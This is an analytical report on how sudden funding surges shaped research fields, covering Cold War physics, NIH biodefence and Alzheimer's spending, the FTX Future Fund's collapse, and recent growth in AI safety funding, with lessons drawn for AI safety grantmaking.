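Forman thought the military had changed the direction of physics. In *Behind quantum electronics* (1987), he wrote that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while their patrons saw it merely as a means to military ends. Kevles is much more favourable in *Cold war and hot physics*, arguing that physics flourished with military support, both in fields with many obvious uses in war, such as microelectronics, and in particle physics, which had few. In his account, this support made physics more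 diverse and tied it more closely to national security.

Each side can point to good examples, and some examples support both. After the war, the US Army Signal Corps gave Columbia University $250,000 a year to continue its wartime research on microwaves. Charles Townes was running that laboratory when he conceived the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Physicists gained a new branch of their subject, but in an area the Army was funding because of its interest in microwave equipment.

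Military money could have diverted most physicists and still left the rest better funded. If only a tenth of the enlarged budget had gone to questions that physicists would have chosen for themselves, those questions would still have had two and a half times as much money as all of basic physics had before the 25-fold increase. But the number of outstanding physicists did not grow 25-fold, and any who spent the 1950s on microwave devices were not working on other problems. Forman's case is therefore stronger as a claim about people than as one about money.

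In the late 1960s, Pentagon auditors concluded that open-ended research at universities had been a poor investment. This also casts some doubt on Forman's account, because if the military had steered physicists as firmly as he suggests, the auditors should have found more useful results.

Kaiser criticises Forman for "dollar determinism", meaning that Forman treats money as explaining everything without showing how it changes anyone's ideas. Kaiser's research on teaching suggests one way it could. The government paid for more students, classes grew, and teachers dropped the questions that were hardest to teach to large groups. This did not require military officials to have any opinion about quantum mechanics. A funder could change a field this way while leaving researchers entirely free to choose their own topics.

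### The fall

In 1964 the American Institute of Physics reported that the United States had 17,300 trained physicists for about 29,000 jobs in 1960. It forecast that the shortage would reach 20,000 by 1970. The institute also ran a register that matched job seekers with employers at physics meetings, and its records show that the forecast was wrong.

| Year | Job seekers | Jobs on offer | Job seekers per job |
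|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 | 3.9 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 |

The register did not include jobs people found in other ways, so these ratios are not unemployment rates. But it covered universities, government laboratories and private companies, and the number of jobs listed fell by 90% in eight years.

The collapse had several causes. The Vietnam War was straining the federal budget, and students were protesting against military research on campus. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct military application, though it later relaxed the rule. The government also ended draft deferments for graduate students. Relations with the Soviet Union improved, which weakened the original reason for the spending, and inflation and slow growth led to further cuts. Military agencies had provided nearly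 all the money for academic physics, so there was no other large funder to make up the difference.

New physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980, while doctorates across all subjects fell by 8%. Research held up much better. The number of articles in *Physics Abstracts* grew by 12% a year from 1945 to 1971 and by about 3% a year from then until 1999. This is roughly what the accelerator model predicts. Universities opened new doctoral programmes throughout the 1960s, and each needed professors. When that expansion ended, so did most of the demand for new physicists, even though the existing departments remained. Medical researchers faced a milder version of the same problem after 2003.

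Some physicists moved into computing or optics, where there was still work. Students who had entered graduate school on the promise of a shortage had not been warned of the collapse. The National Science Foundation made the same mistake in the 1980s, when it predicted that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. Physics enrolments rose nearly to their old peak, but then the Cold War ended, and by 2002 the number of new doctorates had fallen 26% from its 1990s high. An expert panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, later concluded that nobody had ever accurately forecast the supply and demand for scientists. A funder who pays for training because of a predicted shortage is therefore relying on a kind of forecast with a very poor record.

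### Physics and fields without an agreed test

By the usual measures, Cold War physics was a success until about 1968, with doctorates, articles and discoveries of new particles all rising fast. From exam notebooks, lecture notes and department files, Kaiser learned of changes that those counts would have missed. Examiners had stopped asking what quantum mechanics means, and a theorist had lost his job because his research problems took too long for students. Such records can show how a field's habits changed and who made the decisions, but they come from the few departments that happened to keep them. They also can't show what physicists would have discovered if they had kept asking the older questions.

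The war years are a poor guide to how fast AI safety could spend money. OSRD could call on scientists whom universities and companies had trained over decades, and most of them expected to leave when the war ended. People who move into AI safety from machine learning will want long-term careers. The wartime laboratories also had users who could tell them whether a device worked. Some safety research has comparable tests, such as whether an AI agent can break out of a sealed computer system. For much of the rest, researchers disagree about what would count as success, and a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

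Cold War physics is the closer parallel to AI safety, since its funders also had no simple test of good basic research. They counted physicists, then built machines and awarded fellowships to match the count. But physics was an old subject, with standard textbooks, compulsory exams and a journal dating from the 1890s. Senior physicists remembered how they had once taught quantum mechanics, and some brought back the old questions when their classes shrank. A young field that grows several times over in a few years will have few people who remember the questions it used to study.

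## Money reserved for one target: biodefence and Alzheimer's research

A small field inside a larger science can draw researchers from that science rather than train them all itself. When a funder reserves a large new sum for anthrax or Alzheimer's disease, thousands of microbiologists or neuroscientists already have laboratories and many of the necessary skills. Some enter the field by changing what they study, some relabel their existing work in the field's terms without changing it much, and the rest stay out. Entry and relabelling both raise the funder's count of grants and researchers, but only entry adds research on the subject.

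### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. Myers studied NIH competitions that each set aside money, usually $2–3 million, for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. Scientists could instead propose their own ideas in NIH's open competitions. Myers paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the targeted competitions they could have entered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800.

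He measured how far each call was from a scientist's existing work using software that compares the call's text with the scientist's earlier papers. Two texts score as similar when both often use the same rare terms, while shared common terms count for little. He then estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer. If a certain loss of similarity lowers that chance as much as a certain sum raises it, a typical scientist would need that sum to accept the change.

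A generous call attracts more applicants, which gives each of them a smaller chance of winning. To account for this, Myers predicted every scientist's probability of entering, added these up to get the competition each applicant should have expected, and held that constant. In one version of the model, this raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%. Even so, a one-standard-deviation difference in similarity changed the chance of applying three to six times as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in money. The effect is concentrated among scientists who are already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), it is about 100 times larger for the top 1% than for someone at the 80th percentile.

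Getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The change of topic is small. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be one of average closeness. It would take the fourfold increase to get the virologist to choose the second project over the first. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) puts the figure for a 30% change in subject, which is common among applicants, at roughly $4 million, more than any of NIH's usual grants pays.

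Myers compared grant winners with unsuccessful applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had applied to competitions with smaller budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the funding call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

These estimates probably exaggerate what a large, lasting programme would have to pay. Most calls were one-off competitions, so scientists who bought new equipment and learned new methods could not count on a second grant to make the effort worthwhile. A programme that promises money for ten years gives them a better reason to retrain. NIH staff also told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so some topics may have been unpopular for reasons other than their distance from scientists' existing work. He also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may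 more than offset the cost of switching.

For a field such as AI safety, the estimates suggest that new money will first attract people whose work is already close to it. A researcher who studies why image classifiers fail may need much less persuading than one who designs faster chips. The estimates also help explain relabelling. If a real change of direction costs millions of dollars, many applicants will instead try writing a new opening paragraph, which takes an afternoon.

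### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to addresses in the United States. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds most of NIH's work on microbes. The figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to its critics.

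| Year | Biodefence budget | Rest of the budget | Biodefence research grants | Other research grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (expected) | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

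The biodefence budget grew 39-fold in four years, and the 2003 figure excludes another $371 million for buildings. NIAID could not have spent all this on ordinary research grants, which took up only 29% of its biodefence budget in 2005, compared with 61% of the rest of its budget. In a progress report, NIAID (2003) describes some of the other uses: contracts to make anthrax and smallpox vaccines, trials of smallpox vaccines, stocks of laboratory materials, breeding and housing of research monkeys, and new secure laboratories.

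NIAID also tried to attract newcomers. In 2002 and 2003 it launched more than 50 biodefence initiatives, about three quarters of them new and the rest expansions of existing contracts. Applications to the institute rose by 30%, mostly in response to these initiatives. One programme encouraged scientists from other disciplines to apply and awarded 69 grants for exploratory work in 2002. By 2003, about 30% of the institute's applications for training grants were for biodefence.

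### The microbiologists' protest

In March 2005 *Science* published *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005), addressed to NIH's director. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and more than 750 microbiologists signed it. The letter argued that biodefence was diverting money and scientists from microbes that did far more harm to public health. It compared the grants NIAID awarded in 1996–2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned a priority bioweapons agent rose from 33 to 497. Grants for harmless model microbes fell 41%, from 490 to 289, and grants for other disease-causing microbes fell 27%, from 627 to 457.

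NIAID pointed out that the later period was eight months shorter. Correcting for that alone reduces the falls to about 32% and 16%. The letter also counted grants from only four review panels, although up to 30 panels were handling grants on bacterial physiology by 2004. It relied on searches of grant summaries, which are a poor guide to what a project studies. For example, the word "plague" appeared in more summaries than there were grants to study the plague bacterium.

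The institute's own table shows no large shift of money away from other research. The budget for everything except biodefence grew by 32% from 2001 to 2005, about as fast as the rest of NIH. The number of other research grants peaked in 2003 and was expected to be 6% lower in 2005, which NIAID blamed on rising costs per grant and a flat budget. All of NIH was in the same position because the doubling of its budget had just ended. In a second protest, 77 NIH scientists did not blame biodefence, according to The Scientist's *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

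NIAID had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its main argument is good. The government had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research, and if NIH had not received the money, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have. The signatories were comparing the real budget with one in which the same money went to general microbiology, an option Congress had never offered.

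Their complaint is harder to dismiss where it concerns people, because extra money for biodefence can draw good scientists away from other diseases even if it leaves every other budget intact. When asked whether researchers were leaving other subjects, NIAID replied that they were still contributing to knowledge of infectious disease, but it gave no figures. In 2004, 25.9% of biodefence applications succeeded, against 23.5% of others, and the average biodefence grant was about 39% larger. Together these differences made a biodefence application worth roughly 50% more in expected money, although some of that must have paid for the higher cost of working safely with dangerous microbes. This incentive was noticeable but far smaller than Myers's fourfold increase, so it would mainly have moved scientists whose work was already close to biodefence.

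### New work or new labels?

Some of the growth in biodefence research came from NIAID reclassifying studies it already funded. Before 2003, it paid for many studies of anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget. It then moved them to the biodefence budget, so a scientist could become a biodefence researcher without changing any experiments or writing a new proposal. NIAID used the money this freed for grants on other microbes.

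The definition of biodefence was also broad. NIAID's list of priority organisms had more than 50 entries, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and common causes of food poisoning. Between 2000 and 2004, its funding for outside research on *Salmonella* rose by 270% and on *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, by 560%, much of it from biodefence money. NIAID cited these increases as a benefit to public health, and it may well have been right. The open letter had listed both as important. But such a broad definition makes the biodefence total a less reliable measure of how much the country learned about anthrax or smallpox.

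Papers on particular organisms are better evidence of entry than a count of grants with "biodefence" in the summary. They are harder to inflate, because someone who publishes data on Ebola has done some work on Ebola. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined the published research on anthrax and Ebola in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* to see whether new security laws had discouraged it. After 2002 there were more papers a year, more authors and a faster inflow of new authors, and more organisations worked together. These figures don't prove a deep commitment, because a laboratory can study a single anthrax protein without keeping the live bacterium.

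Authors also left these subjects at a higher rate after 2002. Dias and colleagues found no such change among researchers who studied *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not cover. The security rules may have driven people out, or some newcomers may have come for one grant and then returned to their earlier subjects, as Myers's winners tended to. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the people who left still had their funding.

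Dias and colleagues thought the rise in cost was their most striking result. *Pathogen Security*, a later article on the regulations, gives the figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. *Pathogen Security* warns against attributing the whole increase to regulation, because the study did not account for the type of research funded. A vaccine project costs more than a laboratory study and may produce fewer papers. The usual delay between grant and paper would also make the later figures look worse. The figures fit the view that a field produces less per dollar when it grows very fast, but they can't show how much of the loss came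 from speed.

The best single test of whether grantees entered the field would be to measure how much the topics of their papers changed after the award, using text comparison of the kind Myers used, and to repeat the measurement after the grant ended. Commitments that take effort are also evidence of entry. A laboratory that wants to keep live anthrax has to register with the government, submit a floor plan, describe its procedures and restrict access, and few people would do that just to relabel their existing work.

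### More laboratories, more ways for things to go wrong

In 2002 NIAID's expert advisers told it that a shortage of secure laboratories was a major barrier to progress. American biosafety rules have four levels. Level 3 is for microbes such as anthrax that can cause lethal infections through the air, and level 4 is for those such as Ebola that also have no vaccine or treatment. By October 2005 NIAID had chosen 13 institutions for new regional level 3 laboratories and was also paying for larger national ones.

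The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) counted 15 level 4 laboratories, up from five before the 2001 attacks, though at least one of the 15 was still being planned. Nobody knew how many level 3 laboratories there were. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies that used, funded or regulated such laboratories, and none had the job of tracking them all, so no agency was responsible for judging the total risk.

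Experts told GAO that every such laboratory carries some risk from human error, so the total risk rises as laboratories multiply, and that new ones with less experience are more dangerous. Suppose an established laboratory has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a new one 2% (both figures are invented). Five established laboratories would have one accident every 20 years on average. Adding ten new ones would triple the number of laboratories but raise the accident rate fivefold, to one every four years.

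By then, Texas A&M University had failed to report staff exposures to dangerous microbes, and a new level 4 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had lost power. Two years later, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) accepted that an emergency explained the initial lack of a national plan, but more than seven years on, GAO still could not find a government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed. In July 2014, after safety lapses at the CDC, GAO again found that oversight was fragmented and relied on laboratories to police themselves, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

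Another worry was that researchers might deliberately misuse their work. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. He had died by then, so no court tested the allegation. If it was correct, the attacks that set off the surge had come from inside biodefence research, and the government had responded by giving many more people the access and skills needed for such an attack.

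The money increased one kind of danger. Whether it increased danger overall depends on how likely a large attack by outsiders was, which experts disagreed about, and how much the new vaccines and treatments would have helped. Mark Wheelis, a specialist in biological weapons at the University of California, Davis, accepted a small increase in secure laboratories but thought the government had greatly overestimated the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) warned that stricter control, through licensing and limits on construction, could slow research on countermeasures. An early count of laboratories and a named agency to track the total would have been much less of a burden.

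### Alzheimer's research after 2015

Funding for Alzheimer's research grew more slowly than biodefence funding, but for longer. A 2011 law required a national plan for the disease, and the first plan, published in 2012, set a goal of preventing and effectively treating it by 2025. NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose sixfold, from $631 million in 2015 to about $3.8 billion in 2024, an average of 22% a year.

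The National Institute on Aging, which distributes most of this money, accepted weaker review scores for Alzheimer's applications than for its other research. A biologist who studied ageing in mice therefore had a strong reason to include dementia in the next proposal, whether or not the experiments changed. From 2018 the institute also offered supplementary funding to scientists with NIH grants unrelated to Alzheimer's if they added some work on it.

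Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to help a laboratory change its focus. The supplements came close, because they let a newcomer try the subject without giving up an existing project, which should help laboratories change fields. They also made relabelling easy, since a cancer laboratory could test one Alzheimer's gene in cells it already had and then return to cancer.

The share of awards going to people new to the field doesn't show which of these happened, because a scientist who relabels their work also counts as new. Better evidence would be how many supplement holders went on to win a full Alzheimer's grant, and how many still published on the disease five years later. Some cases would still be doubtful. Age is the biggest risk factor for Alzheimer's, so a study of ageing blood vessels may be relevant to dementia even if its author had never thought of it that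 way. AI safety has a similar problem, since much ordinary work on making AI models reliable might also make them safer.

A larger budget can also reinforce the dominant theory. Since the early 1990s, much Alzheimer's research has started from the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Critics complained that its supporters had too much influence over grants and journals. If the same people had judged the new applications by the same standards, amyloid research might have grown sixfold along with the budget.

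That does not seem to have happened. NIH used the increase to support research on inflammation, blood vessels, genetics and tau, another protein that accumulates in the disease. It also paid for a partnership with drug companies in which scientists have nominated hundreds of possible targets for new drugs. But nominating a target is much cheaper than testing a drug against it, so the number of nominations is weak evidence of how far researchers have moved away from amyloid.

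The first drugs shown to slow the disease do target amyloid. Lecanemab won full US approval in 2023, and donanemab followed in 2024. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Neither drug is good evidence for or against the surge, because drug companies paid for the decisive trials and both drugs were already in human testing before 2015. Treatments based on ideas that NIH began to fund after 2015 would mostly still be in development, so the national plan's target date came too early to judge what the extra money had achieved.

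## The FTX Future Fund and the debate over free spending, 2022

AI safety had an earlier and much shorter funding wave in 2022. Much of the field's philanthropic money came from effective altruism, a movement that urges people to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its best-known members, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was worth $26 billion at his peak and planned to give his fortune away. His main grant-making fund opened in February 2022 and failed that November, when FTX went bankrupt.

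### A fund designed to spend quickly

In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the FTX Future Fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if it found enough good projects. It supported work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. It particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

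The fund began with an open call that gave anyone three weeks to apply, and it decided most applications within about two weeks. It also gave outside individuals, called regrantors, budgets from which to recommend grants. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 people. By early April more than 100 had budgets, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the treaty banning biological weapons and recommended a grant of $175,000 for the student to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within a day, in time for the student to accept the grant instead of a job at a law firm.

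In a public update, the FTX Future Fund reported these totals up to mid-June. They don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | $5 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $11 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | $20 million |

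Staff therefore gave out more than half of the money in the ordinary way, by choosing the grants themselves. These grants included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran conferences and supported student groups. Effective altruism itself received $34 million in all, compared with $20 million for AI.

The fund liked regranting best. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and most of the projects it funded were new to staff, who would not otherwise have known about them. But more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. Staff also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving much extra weight to the regrantor's judgement.

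The open call disappointed the fund, which had hoped that technology entrepreneurs from outside the movement would propose new projects. Most of the promising applications came from people who already belonged to the movement or worked on its causes. This fits Myers's research on NIH competitions, in which money mainly attracted scientists whose work was already close to the topic. One reader of the update objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a good idea. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, although the fund had wanted projects that started small and could grow. The fund also said that many applications seemed "relatively shoehorned into our areas of interest", a sign of relabelling.

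The fund had up to $1 billion to spend, but it turned down most of the open-call proposals that its own reviewers thought worth a close look. First reviewers gave about 340 of the more than 1,700 applications at least six points out of ten, and the fund supported 18% of those, or roughly 61. Nearly nine in ten of its open-call grants came from this top fifth of applications. The high-scoring proposals it rejected may have fallen short of its standard on a second reading, or it may have lacked the staff to investigate them. The update supports both explanations, since staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases and did not want to hold another call until they had more capacity.

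The people who had designed the programmes made these judgements early, when few grantees had produced anything to assess. The fund planned a fuller review after the regranting trial ended that autumn. It had randomly given some participants either their own budget or only the power to recommend grants, which would have allowed a fair comparison. FTX collapsed within weeks of the trial's planned end.

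### The collapse

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites an unnamed source who said that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive. A forum commenter later estimated that the Future Fund had awarded $150–200 million in total. If both figures are right, recipients lost roughly half of that total.

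The loss hurt individuals more than established organisations. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to replace it. He found no other funder and left the day after the deadline (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). The news organisation ProPublica had already received the first part of a $5 million grant from a related foundation. When the foundation put the rest on hold, ProPublica's editors told staff that they remained committed to the reporting (Fortune, 2022).

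Grantees who had been paid since mid-August risked having to give the money back, because American bankruptcy law can require recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a filing. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received money from its bankrupt companies to send it back by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who refused. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. He said none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

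This put grantees in an awkward position, because money they had saved was easier to return than money they had spent. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on vaccines and pandemic preparedness, had not touched the $350,000 it received in August, but it had already spent an earlier $25,000 from one of the bankrupt companies. Some larger organisations repaid money. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), a post on the movement's online forum, noted that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative returned money voluntarily and that the charity Effective Ventures repaid some in a settlement, but did not know how often FTX had recovered grants.

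Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had turned down $7.5 million from the Future Fund after checking the offer, and the research organisation MITRE had turned down $485,000. Neither would tell Bloomberg why, so their reasons may have been unrelated to fraud. Ridge Barker, a lawyer, thought it unfair to expect charities to find what large investors with far greater resources had missed.

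The freeze in NIH's budget after 2003 reduced the number of new grants but left existing ones in place. FTX's collapse stopped both new grants and promised payments on the same day, and put some past payments in doubt.

### What members feared

Effective altruists had started arguing about the money months before it disappeared. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* lists six widely read posts from March to May 2022. In the earliest, *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, Nathan Young (2022) wrote that he had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university. He found it surreal that he could now consider applying for a salary five times as high.

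Frugality had saved the movement money and given colleagues good reason to trust one another's motives. In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff worked in a basement room and started on £15,000 a year, and someone who accepted those conditions probably cared about the work. By 2022 student groups could offer restaurant dinners, free retreats and flights to conferences. Members who thought this spending worthwhile still worried about how it looked. One reported having to defend the spending more often than the movement's ideas, sometimes to people who were otherwise sympathetic.

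A related worry was motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for whatever suits one's interests, which can do harm even when nobody is dishonest. A first-year student who earned money and free travel by running a group had less reason to question the beliefs behind it. The best-funded causes also rested on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, and evidence about the distant future is hard to get. Some organisers privately doubted longtermism but chose longtermist work because it was well funded.

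Others expected dishonest applicants. A writer using the name CitizenTen warned in April 2022 that "the vultures are coming". *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes CitizenTen's descriptions of people boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause, and of private chat groups that shared ways to game applications. One programme was offering teenagers $50,000 with no conditions. When pressed for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that the evidence was hearsay and anecdote and that the problem was not yet common.

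The most pessimistic argument was that grift would grow until it took nearly everything. The argument was based on an analogy with how some large companies decay. A manager who cares only about promotion puts all his effort into getting promoted, so he tends to rise faster than a colleague who cares about the product. He then favours people like himself, who won't expose him, and controls what his superiors hear. If charities worked the same way, funders would find it increasingly hard to tell good projects from bad ones, and honest people would leave.

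Critics of this argument replied that grantees had to show results before they could get more money, and that a skilled fraudster could earn more elsewhere. Requiring results protects a funder only to the extent that the funder can recognise them. A funder can count the bednets a charity distributes, but experts may disagree for years about whether a theoretical AI safety project achieved anything.

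### The case for spending more

The best-known reply came from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism and belonged to the Future Fund's team. He accepted most of the risks that critics had raised but thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. By his figures, sympathetic donors had so much wealth by then that they would have had to give away about $2 billion a year just to spend their investment returns. He argued that leaving this money unspent also had victims, because charities could use it to save lives. He added that people notice a wasteful project but blame nobody when a good organisation is never created.

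MacAskill also argued that a funder expecting to spend far more later should make many small bets to learn what works. In his example, the funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 achieve nothing. The other reveals a project that can use $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next-best option. That gain is worth $20 million, twice the $10 million spent on the grants.

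The example is sound, but it depends heavily on its numbers. With a gain of $20 million per success, the funder breaks even if one grant in 200 succeeds. If the successful project is only 5% better than the alternative, the gain is $5 million and the funder needs one success in 50. The funder also has to recognise a success, so the argument is stronger for vaccines, which researchers can test, than for research whose value remains in dispute.

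Other members defended generous pay, arguing that low salaries had kept out people with children, people from poorer families and people who wanted an ordinary middle-class life, some of whom might have been very good at the work. One person who recruited for the movement heard more candidates ask why such important work didn't pay more than ask why it paid so much. Good pay can attract both able people and opportunists, so this reply doesn't refute CitizenTen's warning, but it does mean that cutting pay to keep opportunists out would risk losing able people too.

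### Weighing the evidence

The only relevant survey appears to be one by organisers of Harvard's effective altruism group, who asked people at a spring retreat how uncomfortable the spending made them, on a scale from 1 to 10. Eighteen people answered, and the average was 3.1. One person chose 9 but may have read the scale backwards. People who dislike free retreats are less likely to attend one, so the survey can't measure how many people the spending had put off.

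The Future Fund's figures are a better test of the claim that money was easy to get. The fund rejected 96% of applications to its open call and found many of them unconvincing or off topic. The publicity had clearly attracted people whose work did not fit, but most of them got no funding. However, the fund could have mistaken a convincing liar for a good applicant, and nobody seems to have counted how many grants went to people who had misled it. Regrants are harder to judge because staff deliberately gave weight to the regrantor's opinion.

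The forum posts are useful mainly as a record of what committed members noticed. They could have exaggerated the problem, because the people who posted chose to do so and an alarming post attracts more readers than a report that nothing has changed. They could have understated it because some people had reasons to keep quiet, including grantees who hoped for more money. The boom was also too short to settle a question about culture. The Future Fund lasted less than nine months, while physics departments took years to drop their conceptual exam questions.

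The collapse did not prove the critics right either, because Bankman-Fried's fraud would have ended the fund even if every grant had been excellent. The collapse did weaken part of MacAskill's case. He had estimated that the movement had raised over $30 billion for about $200 million spent, a return of 150 to 1, and most of the recent increase came from FTX. He believed the return looked very good even without FTX, but the example that had made large bets on recruitment seem so attractive was a fraud.

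### How people use the episode now

As Anthropic's staff grew rich, effective altruists returned to the subject. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, the author regrets that FTX's fall ended the earlier debate before the movement had worked out how plentiful money affects a community that relies on trust. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion thread on the same forum, starts from the premise that the movement was unprepared in 2022 and asks how to do better.

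One sceptic replied in December 2025 that such talk was premature. He gave rough odds of 50% that Anthropic would list its shares within two years, 50% that its rich staff would then give heavily to the movement's own funds and organisations, and 50% that worrying in advance would help. He put the combined chance at about 10%, but stressed that these numbers were only illustrative. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so multiplying his other two odds would now give 25%. He also expected the new donors to give directly to charities they had chosen, and to do so more carefully than Bankman-Fried had.

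Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) contrasts FTX with Anthropic, which sells a real product. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told the publication that charities would not have to return gifts of honestly earned shares even if the AI industry crashed. But a pledge of unsold shares can still lose value, and a charity that had hired staff in expectation of the money would then face much the same funding gap as FTX's grantees did.

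*Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* (2026) repeats the warning about vultures. It objects to the publicity around Ransohoff's estimate of $37–100 billion a year, comparing it to a billboard for scammers. The author assumes that donors will spend almost all of this money according to effective altruist principles, which is very unlikely, since more than half of the wealth in Ransohoff's total belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. The money would also be hard to keep secret, because Anthropic's founders have publicly pledged to give away most of their wealth. Secrecy would hide the money from the able outsiders whom the Future Fund failed to reach.

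A more practical suggestion, from a reader of *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, is to ask applicants for some useful work on the problem that others have not done, such as a detailed analysis or a small side project. Such work is harder to fake than enthusiasm. After reading its 1,700 applications, the Future Fund had similarly found first drafts and prototypes much more interesting than descriptions of what someone hoped to do. But unpaid work takes spare time, so the requirement could exclude some of the people with families or little money whom better pay was supposed to attract.

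## How AI safety funders and organisations are growing, 2024–2026

The FTX Future Fund tried to spend quickly by letting outsiders choose many of its grants. Coefficient Giving, which now has far more to spend, has mainly changed how its own staff work. Its leaders want to move quickly because they think AI powerful enough to transform society may be only a few years away, and because they want the field to have organisations ready for the new donors who may follow. Since organisations take time to grow, the leaders consider money received now more valuable than money received in two years.

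### Faster decisions and larger grants

A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff also spend less time on each investigation and have dropped steps that caused delay. In one case, they approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The old steps may have caught some mistakes, but Coefficient Giving gives no figure for how often they changed a decision.

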